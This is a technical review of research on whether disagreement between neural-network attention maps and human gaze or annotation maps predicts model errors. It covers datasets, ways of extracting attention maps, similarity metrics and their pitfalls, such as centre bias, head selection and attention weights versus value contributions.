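# Does a mismatch between model attention and human attention predict a model's errors?

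## The claim and the ways to test it

A neural network that answers a question about a picture relies on some parts of the picture more than others. Researchers can score each image region, or each word in a text, by estimating how much the model weighted or depended on it. These scores form a model attention map. Researchers build a comparable human attention map from eye-tracking, from the regions people uncover with a mouse, or from annotators' marks. Attention alignment is the measured similarity between the two maps. The claim is that low alignment is associated with wrong answers. If this is true, researchers could use a mismatch to flag a possible error before knowing the correct answer, and it might also help them find the cause.

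### The VQA-HAT study

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, made an early large comparison of human and model attention. They showed online workers a blurred photograph and a question about it, and the workers sharpened regions by rubbing over them with the mouse. The team piloted three variants. In the first, workers saw only the blurred photograph and the question. In the second, they also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer. The third added the sharp original. A separate group then tried to answer from the partly sharpened pictures. They scored 75.2% on pictures from the first variant, 78.7% on the second and 71.2% on the third, against 80.0% on untouched photographs. The regions sharpened in the second variant therefore kept nearly everything a person needs to answer,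 but they don't record how people naturally look at a picture, because the workers already knew the answer.

The resulting dataset, VQA-HAT (for Human ATtention), contains attention maps from about 800 workers for 58,475 training and 1,374 validation question-image pairs. Das and colleagues compared the human maps in the validation set with those of two question-answering models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and the Hierarchical Co-Attention Network (HieCoAtt), which produces separate maps for words, phrases and the whole question. They shrank every map to a 14 × 14 grid, ranked the cells by attention, and correlated the human ranking with the model's ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

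| Map compared with the human maps | All validation items | Centre-weighted human maps removed |
|---|---|---|
| SAN | 0.249 | 0.038 |
| HieCoAtt, word level | 0.246 | 0.062 |
| HieCoAtt, phrase level | 0.256 | 0.048 |
| HieCoAtt, question level | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Generic saliency model | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Another person | 0.623 | not reported |

The generic saliency model predicts where people look when they view a picture without being asked a question, and it matched the human maps far better than either question-answering model. Much of that match comes from centre bias, the tendency of people to look at the middle of an image. A fixed central blob scored 0.458. When the team dropped every human map that correlated positively with the blob, the saliency model's score fell below zero, while the question-answering models kept a small positive score. The conclusion that the question-answering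 models did not seem to attend to the same regions as people holds with or without those maps.

HieCoAtt answered 62.1% of questions correctly and SAN 58.9%, and Das and colleagues noted that alignment with human attention seemed to rise slightly with accuracy. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two models, their correlations with human attention differed by at most 0.015 on the full set, and HieCoAtt's word-level map scored slightly below SAN's. The correlations are also averaged over right and wrong answers together, so they cannot show whether the mismatched items were the ones the models got wrong.

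*Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that search maps from Gemma, a vision-language model (VLM, a model that takes images and text and produces text), correlated 0.70 on average with the fixations of people searching for the same object, but only 0.16 with those of people viewing freely. Raw correlations are hard to compare across studies, however, because the human ceiling, the similarity of one person's map to another's, varies. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) reports a ceiling of only 0.248 for two people describing the same photograph. A model score of 0.25 would reach that ceiling, but it was well under half the ceiling in 2016.

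### Attention weights and fixations

The word "attention" covers two rather different things in these comparisons.

In a model, it is a piece of arithmetic. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the version that transformers use, the family of networks to which most current language models and VLMs belong. The network splits its input into pieces (words or parts of words, and small patches of an image) and represents each as a list of numbers, a vector. From these vectors it computes a query for the piece it is currently updating, and a key and a value for every piece it may draw on. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, which is high when the two vectors point the same way, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ to stop the scores growing too large. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into positive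 weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

The numbers $a_i$ are the attention weights. If three image patches score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so about two thirds of the mixture comes from the first patch.

One such calculation is called an attention head. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in each attention layer and stacked many layers, so a single answer comes with many sets of weights, and researchers must choose which to use or average. Christian and colleagues, for instance, reported the one head out of 32 that best matched human attention in each of their transformer models. The 2016 models were simpler and used the question to compute weights over image regions, but the weighted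 sum works in much the same way. Researchers dispute whether such weights show what an answer depended on. Some studies instead use attribution methods, which estimate the influence of each part of the input from gradients or from the effect of changing the input.

The usual measure of human attention is where the eyes stop. Williams and Castelhano (2019) review the basics in *The Changing Landscape*. Only about two degrees of the visual field are sharp, so people move their eyes around three times a second to bring new things into that area. Each movement usually takes less than 50 milliseconds, and the brain takes in little during it. Between movements the eyes rest for perhaps 100 to 400 milliseconds, which is called a fixation. People attend to the places they fixate, but they can also attend to places they aren't looking at. Researchers turn fixations into a map by putting a blurred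 spot at each one, often weighted by how long it lasted.

A person takes in a scene bit by bit, while a model layer weights every image patch at once. Saying that a model "looks" somewhere means that a map of its attention has its highest scores there.

### Three versions of the claim

People who say that attention mismatch predicts errors can mean quite different things:

1. The item-level version: a given model errs more often on items where it looks elsewhere than people do.
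2. The model-level version: models that look less like people are less accurate overall.
3. The causal version: making a model look where people look removes errors.

It is easy to slide from one to another, and none of them implies the rest.

One model could have an average alignment of 0.5 and answer 60% of questions correctly, while another has an average of 0.3 and answers 80% correctly. If alignment within each model is higher on the questions it answers correctly, the item-level version of the claim holds for both models but the model-level version fails. Such a case is plausible because design alone can shift alignment a great deal. Christian and colleagues trained four captioning models on the same data, varying only the image encoder and the text decoder. The two with an LSTM decoder, an older recurrent design, reached 81–89% of the human ceiling, and the two with a transformer decoder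 reached 47–74%. Yet the LSTM maps, though they ranked the image patches in a fairly human order, were almost flat, spread over about 195 of 196 patches. A small model of this kind, with about 63 million parameters, also scored about as well as two general VLMs with 7 and 9 billion.

The model-level version of the claim can also be true on its own. Better training data might raise both accuracy and alignment with human attention from one model to the next. Each model's remaining errors might still come from bad arithmetic or missing knowledge, and be just as common on items where its attention matches human attention as on items where it doesn't.

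The causal version of the claim, that aligning a model's attention with human gaze improves its performance, is the one with practical appeal. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) calls this a "core premise". Training the model to match human gaze raised the share of its ten most-weighted patches that fell within the human gaze area from 42% to 68%, and task performance rose too. But the closer alignment may not have caused the improvement, since both followed the same extra training, and in other studies the two have not risen together.

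Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, trained a vision-language model to name image locations as it reasons, and measured how well those locations predicted human fixations. Their alignment measure therefore concerns the named locations, not attention weights inside the model. Before training, the model's alignment was 0.46 bits per fixation and its accuracy was 55.5%. Training on examples with a reasoning step for every human fixation raised alignment to 1.04 but left accuracy at 55.9%. Training on examples that used the fixations only as hints raised alignment less, to 0.84, but raised accuracy to 65.3%. As a control, the team repeated the every-fixation training with the human data assigned to the wrong items. Alignment fell to 0.01, while accuracy stayed at 55.8%. In that setting, closer alignment with human fixations was not enough to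 improve accuracy and was apparently irrelevant to it.

If the causal version is true, training can also make the item-level version false. If training eliminates every error caused by misplaced attention, the remaining errors have other causes, and comparing the trained model's right and wrong answers will show no link between attention and errors.

### The four cases

On a single item, a model may or may not attend where humans do, and its answer may be right or wrong. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Interest*, give examples of all four combinations from an image classifier. They used an attribution method to produce the model's map. Their evidence region, the part of the input that annotators mark as needed for the answer, was a box around the labelled object.

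| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Looks in the human place | Nearly every pixel in the box around a trailer truck supports "trailer truck" | The model relies on a snowploughing truck itself but answers "pickup" |
| Looks elsewhere | The tracks around an electric locomotive support the correct label | Snow in the background leads the model to answer "arctic fox" |

The truck and arctic fox examples fit the claim, but the locomotive and snowplough examples do not. If cases like the latter two are common, a mismatch predicts errors poorly, even if there is some statistical link between them.

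Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, counted how often a model was right or wrong when its attention was reasonable and when it was not. The model classified photographs of people as male or female, and three annotators voted on whether each attention heatmap was reasonable, meaning that it highlighted enough of the person to decide and no irrelevant objects. In one image the heatmap highlighted a bicycle instead of the man, and the answer was still correct; in another it highlighted a man's beard, and the answer was wrong. Of 750 test images, 339 had reasonable heatmaps, and the model classified 306 of these correctly and 33 incorrectly. The other 411 had unreasonable heatmaps, and the model classified 310 of these correctly and 101 incorrectly.

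The item-level version of the claim holds in these counts, since the model erred on 25% of images with unreasonable maps and 10% of the others. Yet the mixed cases make up 46% of the total. Flagging every unreasonable map as a likely error would have caught three quarters of the errors, but three quarters of the flags would have been false alarms.

Gao and colleagues then trained the model further on maps that a person had corrected. Compared with the same further training without those maps, the share of reasonable maps rose from 45% to 82%, while accuracy went from 82.1% to 82.9%. Errors fell from 134 to 128, but the number of errors with a reasonable map went up from 33 to 94. Most of the errors had simply changed cells. (In a separate test with few training images, the method did improve accuracy significantly.)

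Studies of recent VLMs report many more errors like the snowplough one. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) shows one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, attending to the relevant details in pictures of three-legged animals. VLMs tend to miscount the legs in such pictures, apparently because memorised knowledge overrides the image. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found across several model families that deeper layers give the evidence region more weight than the rest of the image even when the answer is wrong. In *R3Sieve*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested questions about small objects in large images and found that in 80.0–93.9% of wrong answers, at least one layer's attention covered all the annotated targets. That criterion is lax, since a model has dozens of layers and only one has to cover the targets, and the figure would count against the claim only if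 the share among right answers were about the same. It does show that missing the targets often doesn't fully explain an error. Cao and colleagues also found that reversing the order of the answer options changed 19% of a model's answers on one benchmark and 46% on another, which no attention map of the image would explain.

### Hard items

Even a clean item-level result may arise because some items are harder than others. A tiny object in a huge photograph, for example, is hard to find and also hard to make out. A model may scatter its attention on such an item and answer wrongly without the scattered attention causing the error.

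An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a test has 100 easy items and 100 hard ones. The model's attention matches human attention on 80% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones, and the model answers 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Suppose also that attention and correctness are unrelated within each group. When the two groups are pooled, the model errs on 23% of the items where its attention matches human attention and 40% of the items where it doesn't, entirely because of the difference in difficulty.

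Hard questions can also make human attention maps unreliable. Das and colleagues found that counting questions often led to incomplete maps in the pilot task where workers did not see the answer. A worker asked how many players were visible might sharpen the area with two of them, answer "two", and never uncover a third. A model that attended to all three players would then score badly because the human map was incomplete.

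How much this matters depends on the purpose. If the goal is only to flag likely errors, it may not matter whether alignment tracks the error or the difficulty behind it, provided it adds something to simpler signs of difficulty such as the model's own confidence. Showing that the model failed because it attended to the wrong place requires comparing right and wrong answers on items of similar difficulty. Comparing repeated attempts by one model at the same question would be better still, because the item stays fixed while the attention and the answer vary. Model-level tests largely avoid the problem when every model answers the same items, but differences in architecture and training can confound them in the same way.

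## Measuring where models and people look

Researchers can map where models and people look, and score how similar the maps are, in several ways. The choice of methods can change the result more than switching models does.

### Recording where people look

Eye tracking gives the most direct record of where people look. For *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) recorded the gaze of 49 people as they answered questions about photographs. Each person read a question, then looked at the picture for as long as they liked. The tracker sampled eye position 2,000 times a second, with an average error of 0.62 degrees of visual angle, and software grouped the samples into fixations. The team made each person's map by placing a Gaussian (a round blob that fades smoothly from its centre) with a standard deviation of one degree on every fixation, then averaged the maps of the three people who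 had seen each item. The dataset covers gaze on both the question and the picture for 3,990 question-image pairs.

Sood and colleagues checked whether the maps captured the parts of a picture that a person needs to answer the question. They used the maps to mask 300 pictures and showed the masked versions to two new people, who answered 62.4% of the questions correctly. People who had seen the whole pictures scored 63.9%.

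Other teams vary the recipe: Christian and colleagues also weighted each fixation by its duration. With text, duration is often the whole measure. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, used recordings of people reading sentences in order to rate a film or to identify a relation between things the sentence mentions. They took the time $t_{j,r}$ that reader $r$ spent on word $j$, divided it by that reader's time on the whole sentence, and averaged over the $R$ readers:

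$$h_j = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\frac{t_{j,r}}{\sum_k t_{k,r}}$$

The division stops slow readers from dominating the average.

Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, give two reasons for the conventional one-degree blur: it roughly matches the area in focus during a fixation, and it allows for the tracker's error. Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer (2026), in *Raising the Ceiling*, tested this convention by building a map from all but one of a picture's viewers and measuring how well it predicted the remaining viewer's fixations. A fixed one-degree blur did so badly that they recommend dropping it. Their method instead adjusts the blur to the local density of fixations, making it narrow where they cluster, such as on a small face, and wider where they are scattered. It also takes into account where people generally tend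 to look. Compared with a fixed blur tuned to each dataset, the full method improved predictions by 5–15% on the median picture and by more than 25% on the worst-affected ones. In an item-level test, a poor match between model and human attention on a picture may therefore be due to an inaccurate human map.

Recording attention with a mouse is cheaper than eye tracking because it works over the internet. In Das and colleagues' VQA-HAT interface, rubbing the same spot again sharpens it further, so the map shows degrees of attention. The workers' pay encouraged them to finish quickly and therefore, as Das and colleagues point out, to uncover as little as possible. An eye tracker also records places people checked and dismissed, which a hurried worker may never uncover. Based on the examples they inspected, Sood and colleagues thought that mouse maps overstate the relevant areas, and they cite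 earlier work in which such maps missed the background context.

Annotators can also mark the important words directly. In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method on 1,138 short programming tasks from two public benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Two programmers with more than five years of Python experience marked the words they considered important for solving each task. On the first 20 tasks, their agreement was 0.68 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They then decided to look for four kinds of keyword: data types, operations, conditions, and properties such as "first" or "all". On later tasks the kappa was 0.72 to 0.73, and they resolved the remaining differences by discussion. The average description has 29.6 words, of which they marked 7. Labels like these record which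 words programmers think they need, rather than which they read longest, and don't show how important each marked word is relative to the others.

How far do these methods agree? Sood and colleagues compared their eye-tracking maps with several alternatives, using the rank correlation introduced above for VQA-HAT.

| Compared with VQA-MHUG's gaze maps | How people's attention was recorded | Rank correlation |
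|---|---|---|
| Other VQA-MHUG participants | Eye tracker, with a question | 0.77 |
| AiR-D | Eye tracker, with a question | 0.71 |
| SALICON | Mouse, no question | 0.63 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse, with a question | 0.61 |
| A fixed central blob | None | 0.47 |

Each row compares two datasets on the pictures they share, so small differences between rows mean little. Still, eye-tracking data agree better with other eye-tracking data than with mouse data. SALICON's workers had no question to answer, yet their mouse data matched the gaze of people answering questions about as well as VQA-HAT's did, which is a slight problem for the mouse method. The blob, which depends on neither the picture nor the question, gets more than 60% of the way to the agreement between participants.

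The task people perform affects a human attention map at least as much as the recording device does. *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity* (Langlois, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) compares human maps of the same 25 images from six tasks. Maps from the three eye-tracking tasks (free viewing, searching for an object and searching for whatever stands out) correlated with one another at 0.72 to 0.86. Maps from a task in which people remembered the position of a dot correlated with those maps at only 0.14 to 0.17. A study that reports a mismatch with "human attention" has therefore shown a mismatch with attention during one particular task.

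### Extracting a map from a model

Researchers could build a model map from raw attention weights, which the network computes anyway, but there are many sets of them. Each head produces a new set for every token (a word or part of one) the model writes, so a model with 1,152 heads that writes a 30-token answer produces 34,560 sets.

The choice of heads matters because heads have different functions. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a VLM with 1,152 heads, *Gaze Heads* (2026) identifies only 100 that attend to the image region the model is currently describing and shift when the description moves to another region. Averaging over all the heads would dilute the signal from these 100, but using only these would leave out other parts of the computation. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) shows this for a task in which a model moves from one panel of an image to the next. The 100 include 23 of the 32 heads involved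 in reading the next panel, but only 4 of the 16 that relay information and none of the 16 that control the output language.

Some studies of reading reported that transformer attention differs clearly from human fixations, while others found strong correlations. Wu and colleagues attribute the contradiction to method, including the choice of layer. A study that found differences had taken the largest weights from the last layer, while one that found a match had averaged the weights in the first layer.

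For images, researchers also have to map the model's attention weights back to places in the picture. This is easy for some of the models that Sood and colleagues tested, which divide the picture into a grid. Others use boxes around detected objects, so the team spread each weight over its box and corrected for the box's size. For the two transformer models, they took the weights from a final step that condenses everything into a single vector. They didn't use the weights inside the main layers because it's unclear how those relate to the original input once the layers have mixed it.

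Attribution methods avoid choosing a head. The gradient-based kind asks how much the output would change if one input element changed very slightly. If $F$ is the model's score for an answer and $x_i$ is the vector that represents word $i$, the word's importance is the size of the derivative:

$$s_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert$$

A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. Researchers also have to decide which answer $F$ stands for. Wu and colleagues used the correct answer, which is reasonable for their purpose, but when the model gets an item wrong, the map is for the correct answer rather than the one the model gave. A comparison of right and wrong answers would need gradients for the answer the model chose.

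Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. Kou and colleagues used one they call BERT masking. They hid one word of the task description and had BERT, an older language model, fill the gap with a plausible substitute. The model under study then wrote the program again, and a word counted as more important if replacing it changed the program more. They also used SHAP, which deletes different combinations of words and divides the effect among them with a formula from game theory. Both methods need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on closed models such as GPT-4. However, both need many extra runs, and deleting words can change the description's meaning.

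A few studies prompt the model instead of examining its internals or using perturbations. In *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments*, Wang and Vallejo (2026) asked GPT-4o to list about 20 to 25 points where people would look in a scene, with a weight for each, and blurred the points into a map. This method measures how well a model predicts human gaze, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture the model itself relies on, so it can't count for or against the claim that attention mismatch predicts errors.

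Kou and colleagues ran twelve methods on the same tasks, which makes their study the clearest demonstration of how much the method matters. Six used attention weights, from the first layer, the last or all of them, added up either while the model read the description or while it wrote the code. Four used gradients and two used perturbation. For each method the team took the five highest-scoring tokens and compared them with the words the programmers had marked. Their F1 score combines the share of picks that people had marked with the share of marked words that the picks recovered. These are the results for CodeGen, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, small by current standards:

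| Method | F1, while reading | F1, while writing |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, first layer | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| Attention, all layers | 16.8% | 25.4% |
| Attention, last layer | 28.6% | 27.3% |
| Gradient × input | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| Gradient | 39.8% | 40.5% |
| SHAP (one score) | 30.0% | |
| BERT masking (one score) | 47.1% | |

Every row uses the same model, tasks and human labels. The method also changes which model looks most human. CodeGen scores highest of the five open models by BERT masking, but fourth by first-layer attention while reading, far behind PolyCoder, which scores 36.4%. Langlois and colleagues found something similar for images. The method of extracting the map explained 35.9% of the variation in how well it matched people, compared with 25.3% for the model's architecture and 1.5% for its training data.

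Kou and colleagues recommend BERT masking because it agreed best with the programmers' attention. That is a poor reason to choose a method for testing whether mismatch predicts errors, because it favors maps that resemble human attention, whether or not they show what the model relied on.

### Scoring the match

Suppose the input has $n$ regions, and region $i$ receives a share $h_i$ of human attention and a share $m_i$ of the model's attention. Each set of shares sums to 1.

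Spearman correlation is the rank correlation that Das and colleagues used. If $d_i$ is the difference between region $i$'s rank in the human map and its rank in the model map, and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A fully reversed order scores −1.

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the shares themselves. It measures distance, so lower is better:

$$\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, m) = \sum_i h_i \log_2 \frac{h_i}{m_i}$$

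It is 0 for identical maps and has no upper limit. If people looked somewhere and the model's share there is close to zero, that one region can dominate the total. Jensen-Shannon divergence tames this by comparing each map with the average of the two, $a_i = (h_i + m_i)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(h \,\|\, a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, a)$$

With base-2 logarithms it stays between 0 and 1, and it doesn't matter which map comes first.

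Other scores use the individual fixations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ instead of a human map. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the places people fixated:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{m(x_j)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the model map. A score of 0 means chance-level agreement, and a score of 1 means people looked at places where the map was one standard deviation above its mean.

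AUC-Judd treats the map as a detector of fixated pixels. Start with only the highest-scoring pixels and gradually admit lower ones. At each stage, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fixations inside the admitted area, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unfixated pixels inside it. The score is the area under the curve that these two rates trace, which *Evaluating Cross-Subject and Cross-Device Consistency in Visual Fixation Prediction* (2025) writes as

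$$\mathrm{AUC} = \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}\; d(\mathrm{FPR})$$

It equals the chance that a random fixated pixel has a higher score than a random unfixated one, so 0.5 is guessing.

Bits per fixation, also called information gain, treats the model map as a forecast of where people will look and compares it with a baseline forecast $b$:

$$\mathrm{IG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log_2 m(x_j) - \log_2 b(x_j)\right]$$

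A gain of one bit means that the map typically gives fixated places twice the probability that the baseline does. The gain means little unless the reader knows the baseline. *DeepGaze IIE* (2021) uses a fixed map of people's bias towards the centre of the image, while Agrawal and colleagues mostly use a uniform map, which is much easier to beat.

Top-k overlap keeps only the model's $k$ highest-scoring regions, $T_k$, and compares them with the set $H$ that people marked or looked at:

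$$P = \frac{|T_k \cap H|}{k}, \qquad R = \frac{|T_k \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. The top-10 overlap in *Gaze-VLM*, 42% before gaze training, is a precision. Random patches would score, on average, the share of the picture that the human gaze area covers, so 42% would be far above chance if that area covered 5% of the picture but close to chance if it covered 40%.

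An invented example shows how these scores can conflict. People make 20 fixations on a picture with five regions while answering a question about what a man is holding. Three models produce maps for the same question.

| | Human fixations | Map A | Map B | Map C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 10 (50%) | 23% | 45% | 52% |
| Face | 5 (25%) | 22% | 20% | 26% |
| Shirt | 3 (15%) | 21% | 8% | 16% |
| Dog | 2 (10%) | 20% | 12% | 0.1% |
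| Sky | 0 (0%) | 14% | 15% | 5.9% |
| Spearman (higher is better) | | **1.00** | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| KL (lower is better) | | 0.43 | **0.27** | 0.61 |
| NSS (higher is better) | | 0.68 | 0.76 | **0.82** |

Each map scores best on one metric. Map A has the regions in the right order, so its Spearman correlation is perfect even though it gives the hand and the dog nearly the same weight. Map B gets the order of the last three regions wrong but has the lowest KL divergence because it gives no fixated region far too little weight. Map C has the best NSS because it is almost exactly right apart from the dog, and that omission barely lowers the score. The dog contributes $0.10 \times \log_2(0.10/0.001) \approx 0.66$ to map C's KL divergence, which is more than the total because the other terms are slightly negative. A map with 20% in every region would have a KL divergence of 0.58, so map C scores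 worse on KL divergence than a map that carries no information.

In real data, too, the ranking can depend on the score used. Bylinskii and colleagues used one person's fixations as a map to predict where 39 people looked in each of 300 images, and compared it with a fixed central blob. The one-person map scored better than the blob on NSS (1.65 against 0.92) and slightly better on AUC-Judd (0.80 against 0.78). On KL divergence it scored 6.19, far worse than the blob's 1.24 and worse even than a uniform map's 2.09, because one person's few fixations leave most of the map near zero. In Wang and Vallejo's comparison of four models, Gemini Pro ranked first on three scores and GPT-4o ranked first on the fourth, which was also KL divergence.

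Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2017), in *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy*, showed that scores would still disagree about which map is best even if models improved. They invented a distribution of fixations, so the truth was known exactly, then worked out the best possible map for each score and found that no single map came first on all of them. The best map for bits per fixation is the true distribution, while the best map for KL divergence against a blurred human map is the true distribution with the same blur.

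Different scores can also agree. Christian and colleagues repeated their comparison of four captioning models with five additional scores and got largely the same ranking. A result that holds under several scores is more trustworthy than one reported under a single score, particularly if that score is KL and the maps are sparse.

### Chance and centre bias

Kou and colleagues report that CodeGen's 20 highest-scoring tokens under BERT masking included 90.7% of the words the programmers had marked. Much of that overlap would be expected by chance, because the average description has only about 30 words. Picking 20 of them at random would recover about two thirds of the 7 marked words.

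This estimate is approximate because the study scores tokens, not words, and long words can split into several tokens. Descriptions also vary in length, and one MBPP task, "Write a python function to find nth bell number", has only nine words. If a description has 20 tokens or fewer, the top 20 include all of them, so every method has 100% recall. The true chance level is therefore quite possibly well above two thirds. The study's table also suggests this, where CodeGen's top-20 recall ranges only from 84% to 91% across the twelve methods, and even first-layer attention, the worst method by top-5 F1, reaches 84%.

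The top-5 scores are more informative. Picking five of 30 words at random would hit a marked word 1.2 times on average, for an F1 of roughly 20%. BERT masking scores well above that, at 47%, but first-layer attention scores only 9%, so those weights go mostly to words that programmers consider unimportant. Wu and colleagues cite one possible reason: BERT gives a lot of attention to a separator mark in its input, and changing that attention does not affect its output, so some attention may do nothing.

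For images, the equivalent of random picking is the central blob, and it is much harder to beat. Christian and colleagues built theirs by averaging people's fixation maps over all the other pictures. When people were describing a scene, it reached 94% of the human ceiling, higher than any of the four models the team had trained. They then recomputed the correlations while statistically holding the blob constant:

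| Map, scene-description task | Raw correlation | With centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|
| Another person (the ceiling) | 0.248 | 0.203 |
| Molmo 7B-D, a general VLM | 0.234 | 0.180 |
| Central blob | 0.233 | −0.005 |
| Captioning model (CNN-LSTM) | 0.222 | 0.109 |

The bottom three have nearly equal raw scores. After the correction, Molmo keeps most of its agreement with people, the captioning model loses half, and the blob has none left.

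Shuffled AUC builds a similar correction into the score. It compares the places people fixated in a picture with places people fixated in other pictures. Those are mostly central too, so a central blob scores about 0.5. Such corrections can go too far. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a model that correctly attends to the subject there also loses credit.

### Why scores from different studies don't compare

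The human ceiling is 0.77 in VQA-MHUG. In Christian and colleagues' study, it is 0.25 for describing scenes and 0.27 for saying what someone in the picture is attending to. Differences between the people tested in Stuttgart and Princeton probably don't explain this roughly threefold gap alone.

Part of the gap may be real, since people look at the same place when they answer a specific question but not when they give an open description. But the calculations also differ. Christian and colleagues compared maps of 256 × 256 points, while Sood and colleagues shrank theirs to 14 × 14 for the comparison with models. Each cell in the smaller grid covers over 300 of the finer points, so locations that are close but different often count as a match.

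The score also depends on whether people's data are averaged before or after the comparison with the model. Christian and colleagues scored a model against each participant separately and averaged the scores, whereas Sood and colleagues averaged three people's maps first. Wu and colleagues tried both methods on the same data and found that BERT's gradients had a correlation of 0.61 with the average reader, but a mean correlation of 0.41 with individual readers. The first figure is higher because averaging readers cancels out personal quirks that no model could predict.

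Dividing a model's score by the ceiling, the agreement between participants, helps only partly. In VQA-MHUG, the lowest image score among the models was 0.509, about 66% of that agreement, but the models were compared with a map averaged across participants, while the participants were compared with each other.

The human ceiling is an estimate, and it can be too low or too high. On one benchmark of photographs, a network trained to predict fixations scored 1.07 bits per fixation, above the estimated human ceiling of 0.87. That estimate was therefore too low, and Agrawal and colleagues raised it to 1.14 with better blurring. An estimate can also be too high, for example when researchers pool everyone's fixations into one map and then test the map on those same fixations. Each person's own fixations then help predict where that person looked. On a sample of 75 images, this added 0.30 to 0.35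 bits to the estimate.

Comparing right and wrong answers within one study avoids most of these problems, because both are measured with the same procedure. But if people disagree more with one another on the items a model gets wrong, the ceiling on alignment is lower for those items, and alignment will drop there even if the model's attention is no worse.

### Picking the most human-like head

Because models have many attention heads, many studies report the one that best matches people. This inflates the result, a bias known as the winner's curse. Suppose 32 heads are all equally human-like and their measured scores differ only by independent random error. The highest score will on average be about two standard errors above the true value, or about three with 784 heads, as in Molmo.

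Choosing the attention head on some images and scoring it on others avoids this inflation. Christian and colleagues split their 200 images into five groups, picked the best head on four, scored it on the fifth, and rotated through the groups. They found that skipping this step would have inflated the correlations by at most 0.003, which is small even compared with correlations of around 0.2. With 200 images and 49 participants, there was little room for a head to score well by luck. The risk is greater in studies with a few dozen images.

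Cross-validation removes the part of the score that is due to luck, but the score still describes only the most human-like head among many. A model with more heads is more likely to have one that happens to track what people look at. Molmo has 784 heads, the other general VLM the team tested has 128, each of the team's own transformers has 32, and each LSTM model has a single attention map.

An attention head that tracks human gaze across a whole dataset may contribute little to the model's answers. If so, its attention could differ from the human attention map on an item without making an error on that item more likely.

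## Whether attention shows what a model used

A mismatch between a model's attention map and a human's can explain an error only if the model's map shows what the model relied on. The network multiplies by its attention weights, but this is only one step in a longer calculation, so the weights may not show what the model relied on.

### Weight times value

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, so an element's influence on the output depends on its value vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a model predicts whether a car may drive on, and one head combines three patches of a street photograph. Real value vectors are long lists of numbers, but in this example each is a single number.

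| Patch | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty sky | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Traffic light | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Parked car | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Output | | | 0.47 |

The traffic light contributes most to the output, and people would look there. But the sky has the largest weight, even though it adds only 0.07 to the output, so comparing these weights with human fixations would show a mismatch. The parked car lowers the output, which its weight can't show because weights are never negative.

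The sky's large weight still affects the output, even though its value is tiny, because it leaves less weight for the other patches. Without the sky patch, the softmax would give the traffic light two thirds of the weight and the car one third, and the output would be 1.33.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, multiplied each attention weight in BERT by the length of the vector it scales, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. The separator mark in BERT's input and ordinary punctuation looked very important by weight alone, but they contributed little by weight times length. For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so its vectors tended to be shortest where its weight was highest. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

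Length is not enough either, because long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore add direction. If $o$ is the head's output and $v_j$ is the value vector of element $j$ (after the head's final matrix multiplication), its contribution is

$$c_j = a_j \times \frac{\lVert v_j \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert} \times \cos(o, v_j)$$

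The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The contributions within a head sum to 1. In the street example they are 0.15 for the sky, 1.28 for the traffic light and −0.43 for the car.

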